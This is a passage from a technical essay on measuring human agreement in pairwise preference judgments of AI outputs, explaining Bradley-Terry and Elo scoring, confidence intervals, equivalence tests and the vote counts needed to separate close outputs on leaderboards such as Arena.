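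| Share who prefer A | Two raters agree | Perfect judge matches one rater | Perfect judge matches the majority of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 52% | 60% | 65% |
| 70% | 58% | 70% | 78% |
| 80% | 68% | 80% | 90% |
| 90% | 82% | 90% | 97% |

In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports and agreed 71.4% of the time. The paper calls this a practical upper bound for models trained on their labels. If experts split in the same proportion on every pair, 71.4% agreement would imply a split of about 83 to 17, and a perfect judge would match a single expert 83% of the time. If they were unanimous on some pairs and evenly divided on the rest, the limit would be 71.4%. The true limit for matching a single expert lies somewhere between these figures, and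 it could be as high as 92% if the test uses the majority of three. The paper's own model reached 65.7%, so it may have had more room to improve than the 71.4% bound suggests.

*Investigating Multilingual Instruction-Tuning* (2024) used human votes to estimate the highest agreement with people that a language-model judge could reach. People who compared answers from two German-speaking models, with "tie" and "both bad" as options, agreed with each other 56% of the time. Individuals matched the majority 59% of the time, and the paper took this as the limit.

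The same arithmetic explains how a judge can appear to beat people. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), raters who chose the more persuasive of two arguments agreed with each other 56.0% of the time, while a language model matched their majority 72.0% of the time. These figures aren't directly comparable, because each person was compared with another person's single vote and the model with a majority vote, in which some individual quirks cancel out. A fairer test compares both the model and one rater with the remaining raters. The model still matched the remaining raters at least as often as the person did in 84.1% of these tests.

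He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, applied a similar correction to language models that rate software, including code summaries and the short messages programmers write to explain a change. They compared each human's ratings with the median of the other humans' ratings, and each model's ratings with the median of all the humans' ratings. Overall, the best judge from each of three earlier studies fell below this human baseline.

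On the items that people disputed most, some of the models still seemed to do better than people. He and colleagues show that the way researchers select the items can produce this result. If they pick items because certain people disagreed, those people will look inconsistent on them, but anyone whose ratings weren't used in the selection won't. On disputed code summaries, a person whose ratings were held out showed the same apparent advantage when put in the model's place. These were ratings, but the same problem should arise when researchers pick near-equivalent pairs because the votes on them were split, then compare a judge with the people who cast those votes.

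### How much people agree in practice

Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, had five experts rank long AI-written answers to computer science questions in sets of three, with ties allowed. Each set took 45 to 50 minutes. In *AttuneBench* (2026), three people chose between replies in emotional conversations. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026) collected three votes on each of 400 pairs of caregivers' replies in dementia-care conversations.

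| Study | What people compared | Ties | Raw agreement | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inbasekar and colleagues | AI-generated videos | Not allowed | 66.9% | α = 0.27 |
| *AttuneBench* | Replies in emotional conversations | Not in the figures | 57.6% | κ from −0.02 to 0.23 |
| *STATe-of-Thoughts* | Persuasive arguments | Few or none | 56.0% | α = 0.12 |
| *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* | Research reports | Few or none | 71.4% | κ = 0.43 |
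| Hwang and colleagues | Answers to research questions | Included | 55.0% | not given |
| Dsouza and Kovatchev | Chatbot replies | Included | 59% | κ = 0.40 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Chinese paintings | Included | not given | κ = 0.37 |
| *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* | Dementia-care replies | Included | not given | κ = 0.52 |

"Few or none" is an inference from the corrected figure, which in both of those studies is almost exactly twice the raw agreement, minus one, as it would be if raters had only two options and used them equally.

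How researchers count ties can affect measured agreement more than how carefully the raters work. Hwang and colleagues' 55.0% agreement figure counts a pair as a disagreement whenever one expert declares a tie and the other doesn't. They say that giving such pairs half credit raises agreement to 82.9%. But half credit could add at most half of the missing 45 points, bringing agreement to 77.5%, so their calculation must have given more credit than that.

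Leaving out ties has a similar effect. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) reports that people agreed on answers to MT-Bench, a set of test questions for chatbots, 63% of the time with ties included and 81% without them. Dropping ties also raises chance agreement from 33% to 50%, but agreement corrected for chance still rises from about 0.45 to 0.62. About a third of the votes were removed, and they came from pairs that somebody found too close to call, which are the most important pairs for a study of near-equivalent outputs.

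*Rating Roulette* (2025) reports 82.7% raw agreement among MT-Bench's human judges but an alpha of only 0.478. If there were two equally common verdicts, 82.7% agreement would give an alpha of about 0.65. Either the judges used the options unequally or the two figures handle ties differently. Either way, someone who saw only the raw figure would overestimate how reliable the labels are.

Agreement also depends heavily on which pairs the raters see. In Hwang and colleagues' study, experts agreed on 55.3% of pairs when comparing the two best systems and 73.1% when comparing one of the best systems with the worst, with the same experts, instructions and way of counting ties. Stiennon and colleagues found the same pattern among the researchers on their own team, who agreed about 65% of the time on two summaries from a single trained model and about 80% of the time when one summary came from a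 weaker model and the other from a human. Raters in *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) agreed 95% of the time about which caption fitted its image better, partly because the two captions in many pairs differed widely in quality.

A dataset with high agreement may have better raters or just easier pairs, and an average over all pairs will usually overstate agreement on the close ones. The well-known figures from early preference training have this problem. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, reports that the labellers who produced the training data agreed 72.6% of the time. A second group, hired without the first group's screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time. The second figure suggests that screening didn't produce the agreement, but neither figure measures how often labellers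 agreed on close pairs.

People agree much more after they discuss the comparisons. In the study by Stiennon and colleagues, agreement among researchers reached about 95% after discussion. Discussion can expose a misreading, such as when someone misses that a summary contradicts the flea-treatment post. It can also lead people to go along with a confident colleague, so agreement after discussion is weak evidence that readers who hadn't taken part would reach the same verdict.

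### Experts and crowd workers

People in one group can agree closely with each other but not with another group. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) reanalysed SummEval, a set of 1,600 machine-written summaries that three experts and five crowd workers had rated from 1 to 5 on coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. The crowd workers agreed fairly well with each other, as one worker's ratings correlated 0.61 to 0.63 with the average of the other four. But the crowd's average ratings correlated only 0.006 to 0.072 with the experts'.

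The two groups seem to have responded to different things. The experts' ratings varied with the system that wrote the summary, while the crowd's varied with the news article being summarised and hardly at all with the system. A language-model judge correlated 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts but only 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowd, so it would have looked useless to someone who had only the crowd's ratings. A much larger model correlated no better with the crowd than a small one did.

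It's unclear how much of this comes from expertise. The experts rated in two rounds and saw their colleagues' first scores before the second, which raised their alpha from 0.41 to 0.71. The crowd workers rated once, without seeing each other's scores. These were also ratings of single summaries. Comparing two summaries of the same article would remove the article's effect on the crowd's scores, but we can't tell from Narayanan's data what preferences would remain.

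*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) used forced choices to compare the preferences of 28 people with postgraduate training in creative writing and 516 college-educated general readers. Human writers and AI models each wrote passages of up to 450 words in the style of a well-known author. When the AI worked from a prompt alone, the trained readers strongly preferred the human passages for writing quality, while the general readers leaned towards the AI ones. Pooling the two groups would have hidden this disagreement, and with enough general readers the pooled result would have favoured the AI.

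The trained readers also agreed with each other more than the general readers did, with a kappa of 0.41 against 0.08 for writing quality. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), which has a similar design, suggests why. Its experts often pointed to the same image or trait as the reason for their choice, whereas its general readers mostly said that a passage flowed well or was easy to follow.

A group can have a real preference even when two of its members agree little more often than chance, but detecting that preference takes many votes. With two equally common options, if every pair divides readers in the same proportion, kappa equals (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of readers who prefer the more popular passage. The general readers' kappa of 0.08 would therefore result if 64% of them preferred one passage in each pair and 36% preferred the other, though some of them may have guessed.

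## How the Bradley-Terry model turns comparisons into scores

The usual way to turn votes into scores grew out of an attempt to measure qualities that have no physical scale, such as good handwriting. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), Thurstone started from the fact that someone who compares the same two specimens on different occasions doesn't always pick the same one. He concluded that the impression a specimen makes on a person varies around a typical value, and that in each comparison the person picks whichever specimen makes the larger impression at that moment.

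The rater's impression of output A is *s*_A + *e*_A, where *s*_A is the output's score and *e*_A is random noise. The rater picks A over B if *s*_A + *e*_A is greater than *s*_B + *e*_B, so the chance of picking A depends on the margin, *s*_A − *s*_B, and on the distribution of the noise.

Thurstone used normally distributed noise. In his simplest version, the noise is equally large for every output and independent between outputs, which gives

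P(A beats B) = Φ((*s*_A − *s*_B) / (σ√2))

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ is the cumulative normal curve. The Bradley-Terry model results if the noise instead follows a Gumbel distribution, which is skewed, with a longer tail on the high side. The difference between two independent Gumbel variables follows the logistic curve.

*The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) gives psychological reasons for assuming either normal or Gumbel noise. The noise in a rater's impression is roughly normal if the impression is the average of many small reactions, and often close to Gumbel if it is the strongest of them. Normal noise might better describe a rater who weighs up a whole summary, while Gumbel noise might better describe one who reacts to its most striking phrase.

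For close outputs, the choice makes almost no difference:

| Share who prefer A | Margin with normal noise (σ = 1) | Margin with the logistic curve | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.18 | 0.20 | 1.13 |
| 60% | 0.36 | 0.41 | 1.13 |
| 65% | 0.54 | 0.62 | 1.14 |
| 99% | 3.29 | 4.60 | 1.40 |

A constant ratio only changes the units. The two models differ on pairs where one item is strongly favored, but Hamilton and colleagues report that their fitted results are usually very similar in practice.

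Under either model, a high score means only that judges tend to prefer the output. Thurstone stressed in *Three Psychophysical Laws* that vote shares don't measure how often judges are correct, because there is no standard outside their judgments for which answer is correct.

### The formula and the fit

The mathematician Ernst Zermelo worked out the Bradley-Terry model in the 1920s to rate chess players, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. It has two equivalent forms:

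P(A beats B) = π_A / (π_A + π_B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*s*_A − *s*_B))

Here π_A = e^(*s*_A) is the output's *strength*, which is always positive. The odds that A beats B are simply π_A / π_B.

To fit the model, the analyst looks for the scores that make the observed votes most probable. If output *i* beat output *j* *w*ᵢⱼ times, the probability of all the votes together, called the likelihood, is

*L* = ∏ (πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ))^*w*ᵢⱼ

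with the product taken over every ordered pair of outputs. At the maximum, the number of wins the model expects for each output equals the number it actually had. No formula gives the strengths directly, but Zermelo found a rule that improves any guess:

new πᵢ = *W*ᵢ / Σⱼ [*n*ᵢⱼ / (πᵢ + πⱼ)]

*W*ᵢ is the output's total wins and *n*ᵢⱼ is the number of times the two outputs met. The analyst starts with every strength at 1 and applies the rule until the strengths stop changing. According to *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* (2026), this procedure converges from any positive starting values if a finite solution exists.

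Zermelo's rule can be slow with many outputs. In *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons*, Newman (2022) rearranged the same equations into a rule that reaches the same answer, sometimes over a hundred times faster. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) warn in their survey, *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, that with some data the faster rule can fail to converge if it updates all the strengths at once instead of one at a time.

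### Three summaries

Suppose raters compare three summaries of the same post, A, B and C, with 20 comparisons per pair. A beats B 12 to 8, B beats C 11 to 9, and A beats C 13 to 7. In total, A has 25 wins, B has 19 and C has 16.

With every strength at 1, the sum in Zermelo's rule is 20/2 + 20/2 = 20 for each summary. The first round gives strengths of 25/20 = 1.25, 19/20 = 0.95 and 16/20 = 0.80. In the second round, A's strength becomes 25 / (20/2.20 + 20/2.05) = 1.33. Further rounds, rescaled so that the scores average zero, settle on these values:

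| Summary | Wins out of 40 | Strength | Score | Elo scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25 | 1.41 | 0.34 | 1059 |
| B | 19 | 0.93 | −0.07 | 988 |
| C | 16 | 0.76 | −0.27 | 953 |

The last column uses the scale of the Elo system for rating chess players, which many leaderboards have adopted. Multiplying a score by 400/ln 10, or about 173.7, and adding a constant, here 1000, converts it to this scale. A lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1, and A's lead of 71 points over B means a win rate of about 60%.

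The votes determine only the margins between scores, so the averages of zero and 1000 are conventions. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), a study of a French site where users compare chatbots, also shifts its ratings to average 1000, which doesn't change any prediction or rank. Newman's convention of averaging the scores to zero has the advantage that an output's strength is its odds of beating an average output. For A, these odds are 1.41 to 1, or a 58% chance.

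The predicted win rates are very close to the observed ones:

| Pair | Observed | Predicted |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 60.1% |
| B over C | 55% | 55.1% |
| A over C | 65% | 64.9% |

The model fits well because the votes nearly satisfy its rule that the odds of A over C equal the odds of A over B times the odds of B over C. The odds are 12/8 for A over B and 11/9 for B over C, which multiply to 1.83. The observed odds of A over C are 13/7, or 1.86. But this is a weak test, because the model can adjust two score differences to match only three win rates. With only sixty votes, the scores are also too uncertain to be sure of the order.

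The model can also fit the data very badly without any sign of it in the scores. Suppose A had beaten B 17 to 3, B had beaten C 16 to 4, and C had beaten A 12 to 8. The win totals are still 25, 19 and 16, and the scores depend only on those totals and on how often each pair was compared, so they don't change. The model would still predict that A beats B 60% of the time, B beats C 55% of the time, and A beats C 65% of the time, when the observed rates are 85%, 80% and 40%.

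Anyone who publishes scores should therefore compare predicted and observed win rates, preferably on votes left out of the fit. *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026) checks whether the scores predict held-out comparisons at least as well as each pair's raw win rate does. If they don't, it treats this as a sign that the model is wrong for the data.

When every pair is compared equally often, as here, counting wins gives the same order as the Bradley-Terry model. The model is more useful when some pairs are compared more often than others, because a win over a strong output counts for more than a win over a weak one.

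### When finite scores don't exist

The Bradley-Terry model can't rank two outputs against each other unless a chain of comparisons links them, and no chain links the landscapes to the flower paintings in the study of Chinese art. The same problem arises between prompts, since nobody compares a summary of one post with a summary of another. Preference models avoid this problem by learning one scoring function for all prompts.

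The best-fitting scores are finite only if, for every way of splitting the outputs into two groups, each group has at least one win against the other. A chain of comparisons linking the outputs doesn't guarantee this. If A wins every comparison, raising its score always makes the votes more probable, so its best-fitting score is infinite.

This condition often fails when there are few votes. Suppose three summaries are equally good, each pair gets one vote, and raters choose by flipping a coin. In six of the eight possible results, one summary wins both of its comparisons and another loses both. Scores are finite only in the other two results, where each summary wins once and loses once, so the fit fails three times out of four.

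The remedy is to add a prior, a mild assumption about the scores made before any votes come in. Newman suggests assuming that an output's probability of beating an average output is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. This is equivalent to giving each output one imaginary win and one imaginary loss against an average opponent. If A beats B, B beats C and A beats C once each, the scores are then 0.91, 0 and −0.91. The model gives A a 71% chance of beating B based on only three votes, so a finite score can still be unreliable.

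### Elo ratings depend on the order of the votes

The Elo system uses the same curve as the Bradley-Terry model, but it updates the ratings after each match instead of fitting all the results together. *SciArena* (2025), which describes a platform for comparing AI answers to scientific questions, gives the rule as

new *R*_A = *R*_A + *K*(*S* − *E*)

*S* is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. *E* is the win probability that the current ratings predict, and *K* sets how far one result can move a rating. An unexpected win moves the ratings more than an expected one. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018) notes that Arpad Elo's original updates correspond to a *K* of 16 or 32.

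Each Elo update uses only the latest result to move the scores a small step towards a better Bradley-Terry fit. *An Analysis of Elo Rating Systems via Markov Chains* (2024) describes this procedure as stochastic gradient descent with a fixed step size. Because the steps don't shrink over time, recent results count for more than old ones.

This can change which output ranks higher. For example, suppose summaries A and B both start at 1000 with *K* = 32, and A wins 12 of 20 comparisons. A finishes about 69 points behind B if A's wins all come first, but about 180 points ahead if B's wins all come first. A Bradley-Terry fit to the same 20 votes puts A ahead by 70 points regardless of their order. Real votes rarely arrive in such long runs, but when outputs are close, a much smaller order effect can reverse the ranking.

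Giving recent results extra weight makes sense for a chess player whose skill changes, but there is less reason to do it for a summary or a fixed version of a language model, since neither changes. For this reason *GenAI Arena* (2024), a platform for comparing generative models, fits the Bradley-Terry model to all its votes and uses Elo only as a scale.

### Different algorithms on the same votes

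*Ranking Unraveled* (Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues, 2025) tested four algorithms on two sets of human votes. Besides Elo and Bradley-Terry, it used Glicko, which extends Elo by tracking how uncertain each rating is, and a Markov chain method, which ranks models by how many imaginary voters end up at each one if they keep moving towards winners. One dataset had 244,978 Chatbot Arena votes on 57 models, with 954 to 30,416 comparisons per model. The other, SLAM, had 2,858 votes on 11 models, with about 500 comparisons per model.

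The four algorithms' rankings differed more on Chatbot Arena, where the schedule was uneven, than on SLAM. Correlations between the rankings ranged from 0.74 to 0.94 on Chatbot Arena and from 0.89 to 0.99 on SLAM. Elo and Bradley-Terry correlated at about 0.95 on both, so most of the changes in rank between them probably involved models of similar strength.

No algorithm was best on every test. The researchers looked for chains in which voters mostly preferred one model to a second and the second to a third, and checked whether each ranking kept the three in that order. Bradley-Terry kept the order for 77% of chains on Chatbot Arena and 57% on SLAM, compared with 68% and 53% for Elo. No ranking could reach 100%, because some chains were cycles. Elo was better at predicting how many comparisons each model would win in held-out Chatbot Arena data, with an accuracy score (F1) of 0.90 against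 0.82 for Bradley-Terry. On SLAM, all four algorithms scored 0.87 or 0.88.

Daynauth and colleagues recommend Glicko for large, uneven datasets and Bradley-Terry for most others. They advise against Elo because its results changed with *K* and with the order of the votes. On SLAM, two models swapped places between two runs of 10,000 random orders each. This is surprising because averaging over so many orders should remove nearly all of the order effect. The way the runs were combined may partly explain it.

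Tang, Wang and Jin (2025), in *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, found smaller differences. They scored predictions of about 1.5 million Chatbot Arena votes by average log loss, where lower is better and always predicting 50% gives 0.693. Elo scored 0.6607 and Glicko 0.6602. A method that used each pair's past win rate, and so could represent any pattern of preferences, scored 0.6619.

A statistical test nonetheless rejected the Bradley-Terry model on these votes (*p* = 0.001) and on seven sets of game results. With 1.5 million votes, a test can detect very small departures from a model, and the similar losses suggest that the departures here were small on average. Small departures matter less for predicting votes in general than for ranking close models, where a small error in the predicted win rate can put the wrong one first.

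### What the model assumes

The model gives each output a single score on a scale shared by all raters. Thurstone thought his own model could safely be extended from one person to a group only if the group "is not split in some curious way" over particular elements of a specimen. Labellers were split over the summaries of the wedding-dress post, with some favouring coverage and others accuracy. If the two camps are the same size and hold their preferences equally firmly, the model gives both summaries the same score, just as it would for two paraphrases.

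Fang and colleagues describe mixture models, which fit separate scores for hidden groups of raters. But win totals often don't contain enough information to separate the groups. The proof that two groups can generally be recovered from pairwise win rates requires at least five outputs, all compared with each other, so it wouldn't apply to three summaries.

A shared scale also can't represent preferences that go in circles. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* gives the example of rock, paper and scissors, which all get the same Elo rating. These ratings predict an even chance for every match, although the winner of each match is certain. So equal scores don't prove that raters find the outputs equally good.

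The assumption also requires that impressions vary by the same amount for every output. Thurstone said researchers shouldn't assume this without testing it. Suppose a bland story and a bold one are equally good on average, but impressions of the bold one vary three times as much. Each would win half of the comparisons between them. If the noise is normally distributed, the bland story would get 24% of the votes and the bold story 38% against a story that is better than both by one standard deviation of the bland story's noise. The bold story would also lose more often to weaker stories. Which of the two scores higher therefore depends on whether their other opponents are mostly strong or mostly weak.

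The model also assumes that judgments are independent, so the likelihood multiplies their probabilities. Suppose the 20 votes on A and B come from four people who each voted five times and mostly repeated themselves. The fit treats these as 20 separate pieces of evidence when there are closer to four. The scores may not change much, but they will look more certain than they are, and the order of a close pair may seem settled.

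Nor does the basic model have a place for anything besides the two outputs' scores, such as which one appeared first. In the three-summary example, B leads C by 0.20. If being shown first is worth 0.20, raters who always see C first would split evenly between the two. An analyst can add position as an extra term:

log-odds of A beating B = *s*_A − *s*_B + *v* · *x*

with *x* equal to 1 if A came first and −1 if B did. *DSArena* (2026), which ranks AI systems by users' choices between data analyses, includes such a term, and *What Wins a Vote?* adds terms for differences in presentation. These corrections remove only the influences that someone thought to record.

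Finally, the model assumes that the odds between two outputs don't depend on which other outputs are available. The psychologist Duncan Luce stated this as an axiom. In the standard counterexample, half of commuters drive and half take a red bus, and then the city adds an identical blue bus. The axiom implies that a third of commuters will now choose each option, but the drivers would keep driving and the bus riders would split between the two buses.

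Paraphrases can cause similar trouble in a ranking. Suppose B beats A 11 to 9, A beats C 13 to 7 and B beats C 11 to 9. A and B each have 22 wins, so their scores are equal. Now add a paraphrase of C that gets the same results against A and B and splits its votes evenly with C. A now has 35 wins and B has 33, which puts A ahead even though raters preferred B in direct comparisons. A moved up only because the set now contains two copies of an output that A beats by more than B does. If the model's assumptions held exactly, results against C would be valid evidence about A and B, and more of them would help. When the assumptions fail, the order of two close outputs can depend on which other outputs are in the set.

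### Recent theory and learned curves

Fang and colleagues recently reported that if pairs are chosen at random, the number of comparisons has to grow only slightly faster than the number of outputs for every fitted score to approach its true value. Comparing every pair would take far more comparisons, since 1,000 outputs form almost 500,000 pairs. The result assumes that the Bradley-Terry model is correct, and it guarantees the right order only for outputs whose true scores are far enough apart. Statisticians still lack a general theory for uneven comparison schedules.

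*Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (Yamasaki, 2026) keeps one score per output but learns the shape of the curve from the votes instead of assuming it is logistic. The method first fits scores with the logistic curve. Then, with those scores fixed, it finds the curve that best matches the observed win rates, requiring only that the win probability never fall as the margin grows. It can then refit the scores to the new curve and repeat.

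The learned curve may be flat at 50% for small margins, so the model can predict an exact tie between outputs whose scores differ slightly, which an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit almost never does. Flat stretches also make the scores less informative, so Yamasaki ranks outputs by Borda count, the sum of an output's predicted chances of beating each of the others.

The isotonic version ranked held-out pairs more accurately in most of Yamasaki's tests, which used simulated data and results from football, baseball and tennis. Yamasaki attributes some of the gain to treating a pair as tied when there are too few data to order it. Too many rounds of refitting made the predictions worse, because the curve began to fit chance patterns in the votes. None of the tests used judgments of texts. A model that allows ties seems well suited to near-equivalent texts, but a tie could mean either that two outputs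 are equal or that there are too few votes to rank them.

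## How many comparisons it takes to separate close outputs

In the three-summary example, A beat B by 12 votes to 8. If the raters had flipped coins, a split at least that uneven would happen about half the time (a two-sided *p* of 0.50). The 95% interval for the share of people who prefer A runs from 36% to 81%. On the Elo scale, A could be anywhere from 100 points worse than B to 250 points better.

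With 20 votes, a difference is statistically significant at the usual 5% level only if the split is 15 to 5 or more uneven. If 60% of people prefer A, a split that uneven will occur only about 13% of the time. When it does, the votes will almost always put A's share at 75% or more, which overstates the true preference.

### Why half the gap needs four times the votes

Suppose the better output wins each comparison with probability 0.5 + *d*. After *n* independent comparisons, its share of wins will be 0.5 + *d* on average, with a standard error (the typical size of the random error) of about 1/(2√*n*). The test reports a difference when the share is more than 1.96 standard errors from 0.5. To have an 80% chance of that, the true share must be another 0.84 standard errors further out, so *d* must equal 2.80 standard errors:

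*d* = 2.80 / (2√*n*), and therefore *n* = 2.80² / (4*d*²) ≈ 1.96 / *d*²

The two 1.96 values are equal only by coincidence. Random error shrinks with the square root of the number of votes, so detecting a gap half as large takes four times as many votes.

| Elo gap | Better output wins | Direct comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 64.0% | 100 |
| 70 | 59.9% | 200 |
| 30 | 54.3% | 1,060 |
| 10 | 51.4% | 9,500 |
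| 2 | 50.3% | 240,000 |
| 1 | 50.1% | 950,000 |

Researchers can collect thousands of votes on two AI systems by pooling many prompts, but hardly anyone will collect 1,060 votes on two summaries of one Reddit post. Even the 25 judgments per pair in Jiang and colleagues' data give 80% power only if about 78% of people prefer the same output.

Votes on other pairs help a little. In the three-summary example, the 20 direct votes give A's lead over B a margin of error of 155 points, and using all 60 votes reduces it to 127. A's lead over C is 106 points, with a margin of error of 129, so 60 votes don't separate any two of the summaries. Indirect votes are less efficient than direct ones. If two models are 2 points apart and meet only opponents whose scores are already known, it takes about 470,000 votes for each model. That total is four times the number required in a direct match.

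### The top of Arena's leaderboard

In early September 2026, the top three text models on the voting site Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena) were Claude Fable 5 at 1507 ±5, Claude Opus 4.6 at 1505 ±4 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 1504 ±11, according to *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly roundup on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Claude Fable 5.1 had only 2,906 votes, while Claude Opus 4.6 had 72,099.

If the errors in two scores are independent, the margin of error for the difference between them is the square root of the sum of the squared margins. For the top two models, which are 2 points apart, this is √(5² + 4²), or 6.4 points, so Claude Fable 5 could be anywhere from 4 points behind to 8 points ahead. Ten equally good models, each with an interval of ±5, would typically have scores spread over about 8 points, with the first more than a point ahead of the second, so a 2-point lead is about what chance alone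 would produce.

By 22 November, Arena (2026) had Gemini 4 Carbon at 1,527 and Gemini 4 Argon at 1,520, with 9.2 million votes on 427 models. An undated Arena table with nearly the same scores lists Google's two leading models at 1,526 ±10 and 1,522 ±5, a gap of 4 points with a margin of ±11. In the software category, the leader was one point ahead, at 1,549 to 1,548. That category had 3.1 million votes, but 427 models form almost 91,000 pairs, so each pair averaged 34 votes.

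### Intervals for scores and ranks

The bootstrap is one way to get an interval. The analyst randomly draws as many votes as there were in the original set, allowing repeats, and refits the scores. After perhaps a thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of an output's scores form its interval. For the 12 to 8 vote, A is ahead in 76% of the new sets, level in 12% and behind in 13%.

Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) compared the bootstrap with a formula called the sandwich estimator in *Chatbot Arena*, and chose the formula because its intervals were narrower in large samples. The formula also remains valid when the Bradley-Terry model is wrong, although the interval is then for the best-fitting scores, which may not describe voters' preferences well. The company formerly called LMArena now also computes its intervals with a formula, partly for speed.

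Since November 2025, when LMArena (2025) announced a new ranking method, the leaderboard has shown a range of possible ranks for each model. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose intervals lie entirely above its own. Its worst possible rank is one plus the number of other models whose intervals reach above the bottom of its own. The fourth model in the undated table scores 1507 ±6, so its interval ends at 1513. Only the top two models' intervals start higher, at 1516 and 1517, so its best possible rank is third, and its full range is 3 to 10. The model in 24th place has only 3,995 votes and a range of 9 to 50.

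Arena calls two models tied if their ranges of ranks overlap, which is a very lenient rule. The top two models both have a range of 1 to 3, and the fourth model's range starts at 3, so it counts as tied with both of them even though its score interval is entirely below theirs.

Calculating a separate 95% interval for each of 427 models is also a problem, because about 21 of the intervals should miss the true score. Chiang and colleagues therefore built one joint set of intervals, designed to have at most a 5% chance of ranking even one model lower than it deserved.

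None of these intervals account for bias. In May 2026, Arena began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had converted into comparisons. The extra votes narrowed the intervals, but they favored the model on the left and any model from the same company as the earlier replies in the chat, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026). Arena added terms to its statistical model to correct for both. When two models are 2 points apart, a bias that shifts the win rate by 0.3 percentage points can cancel the gap or double it, and collecting more votes of the same kind won't remove the bias.

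### Showing that two outputs are close enough

Failing to find a difference between two outputs doesn't show that they are equal, because the study may have been too small. With twenty votes, a study will usually miss the difference even when 60% of people prefer one output.

An equivalence test can provide evidence that a gap is small. Before collecting votes, the researcher chooses the smallest gap that would matter, say 30 Elo points, which corresponds to win rates of 45.7% and 54.3%. The researcher then tests whether the data rule out a gap of 30 points or more in either direction. At the 5% level, this means checking whether the 90% interval for the win rate lies between those two limits.

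| Votes | A's share | 90% interval | Difference found? | Equivalent within 30 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60% | 39% to 78% | No | No |
| 1,000 | 51% | 48.4% to 53.6% | No | Yes |
| 1,000 | 58% | 55.4% to 60.6% | Yes | No |
| 100,000 | 51% | 50.7% to 51.3% | Yes | Yes |

Both tests are inconclusive with twenty votes, but with 100,000 they show that there is a difference and that it's too small to matter by the standard the researcher chose.

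Showing equivalence takes about as many votes as finding a difference. If two outputs are exactly equal, a researcher needs about 1,150 votes for an 80% chance of showing that the gap is under 30 points, and about 10,300 for a limit of 10 points. Because the result depends on the limit, a researcher who picks it after seeing the votes can make almost any two outputs appear equivalent.

Passing an equivalence test shows only that the population is almost evenly split between two outputs, so a pair that people disagree about, like the wedding-dress summaries, could pass as easily as two paraphrases.

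### Changing the leader by deleting two votes

In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change a leaderboard's top model. Their method estimates how much each vote contributes to the leader's advantage, deletes the votes that contribute most, and refits the scores to check whether the order has changed. The method may miss a smaller set that would also change the top model.

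In a Chatbot Arena dataset of 57,477 votes, deleting two votes put one version of GPT-4 ahead of another. In both votes, the version that had been second had lost to a much weaker model, ranked 43rd in one case and 45th in the other. Under the Bradley-Terry model, such losses are strong evidence against the loser because they are very unlikely. Deleting three votes changed which models were in the top five.

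Two votes could decide first place only because the two versions were nearly tied. Deleting 1% of the votes at random left the top model unchanged in 77 of 100 trials. Arena's ranks based on intervals were more stable, but deleting 29 votes still changed which models shared first place.

A lead that disappears when a small percentage of votes is deleted can still be statistically significant if the dataset is large. In a direct match with 57,477 votes, a lead of about 470 is just significant, and deleting 470 of the leader's wins, or 0.8% of the votes, erases it. Percentages can also make small datasets look robust. Huang and colleagues counted a set of tennis results as robust at their 1% threshold because changing the leader required removing 2.16% of the matches, which was only six of 278.

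The leader on MT-Bench was harder to displace, and doing so required removing 92 of 3,355 human votes. Huang and colleagues suggest that the benchmark's expert raters and carefully written questions may explain this. MT-Bench also included only six models, so the gap between first and second may have been larger.

### Choosing which pairs to compare

Comparisons between evenly matched outputs are the most informative. If one output has a probability *p* of beating another, the information a vote provides about the gap between their scores is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*). This product is 0.25 for an even match and 0.083 when the outputs are 400 Elo points apart, so a vote on the even match provides about three times as much information. *Adaptive pairing* uses the results so far to choose informative pairs, often ones with similar scores.

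Chiang and colleagues chose pairs with probability proportional to how much one more vote would shrink the pair's confidence interval. Under this rule, a pair with 100 votes comes up about 32 times as often as an equally unpredictable pair with 1,000. When fitting scores, they gave less weight to votes on pairs that were sampled more often, so that those pairs wouldn't dominate the result. *pairwiseLLM* (Mercer, 2026) is software for adaptive pairing that uses language models to judge writing.

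Adaptive pairing uses fewer votes on pairs whose order is already clear, but a close pair still needs about 1.96/*d*² direct comparisons. Under LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy*, a new model is five times as likely to be selected until it has 3,000 votes. Testing continues until then, or stops earlier if the model's interval separates it from its neighbours. Three thousand votes give an interval of roughly ±12 points, but the top ten spanned just 15 points in early September.

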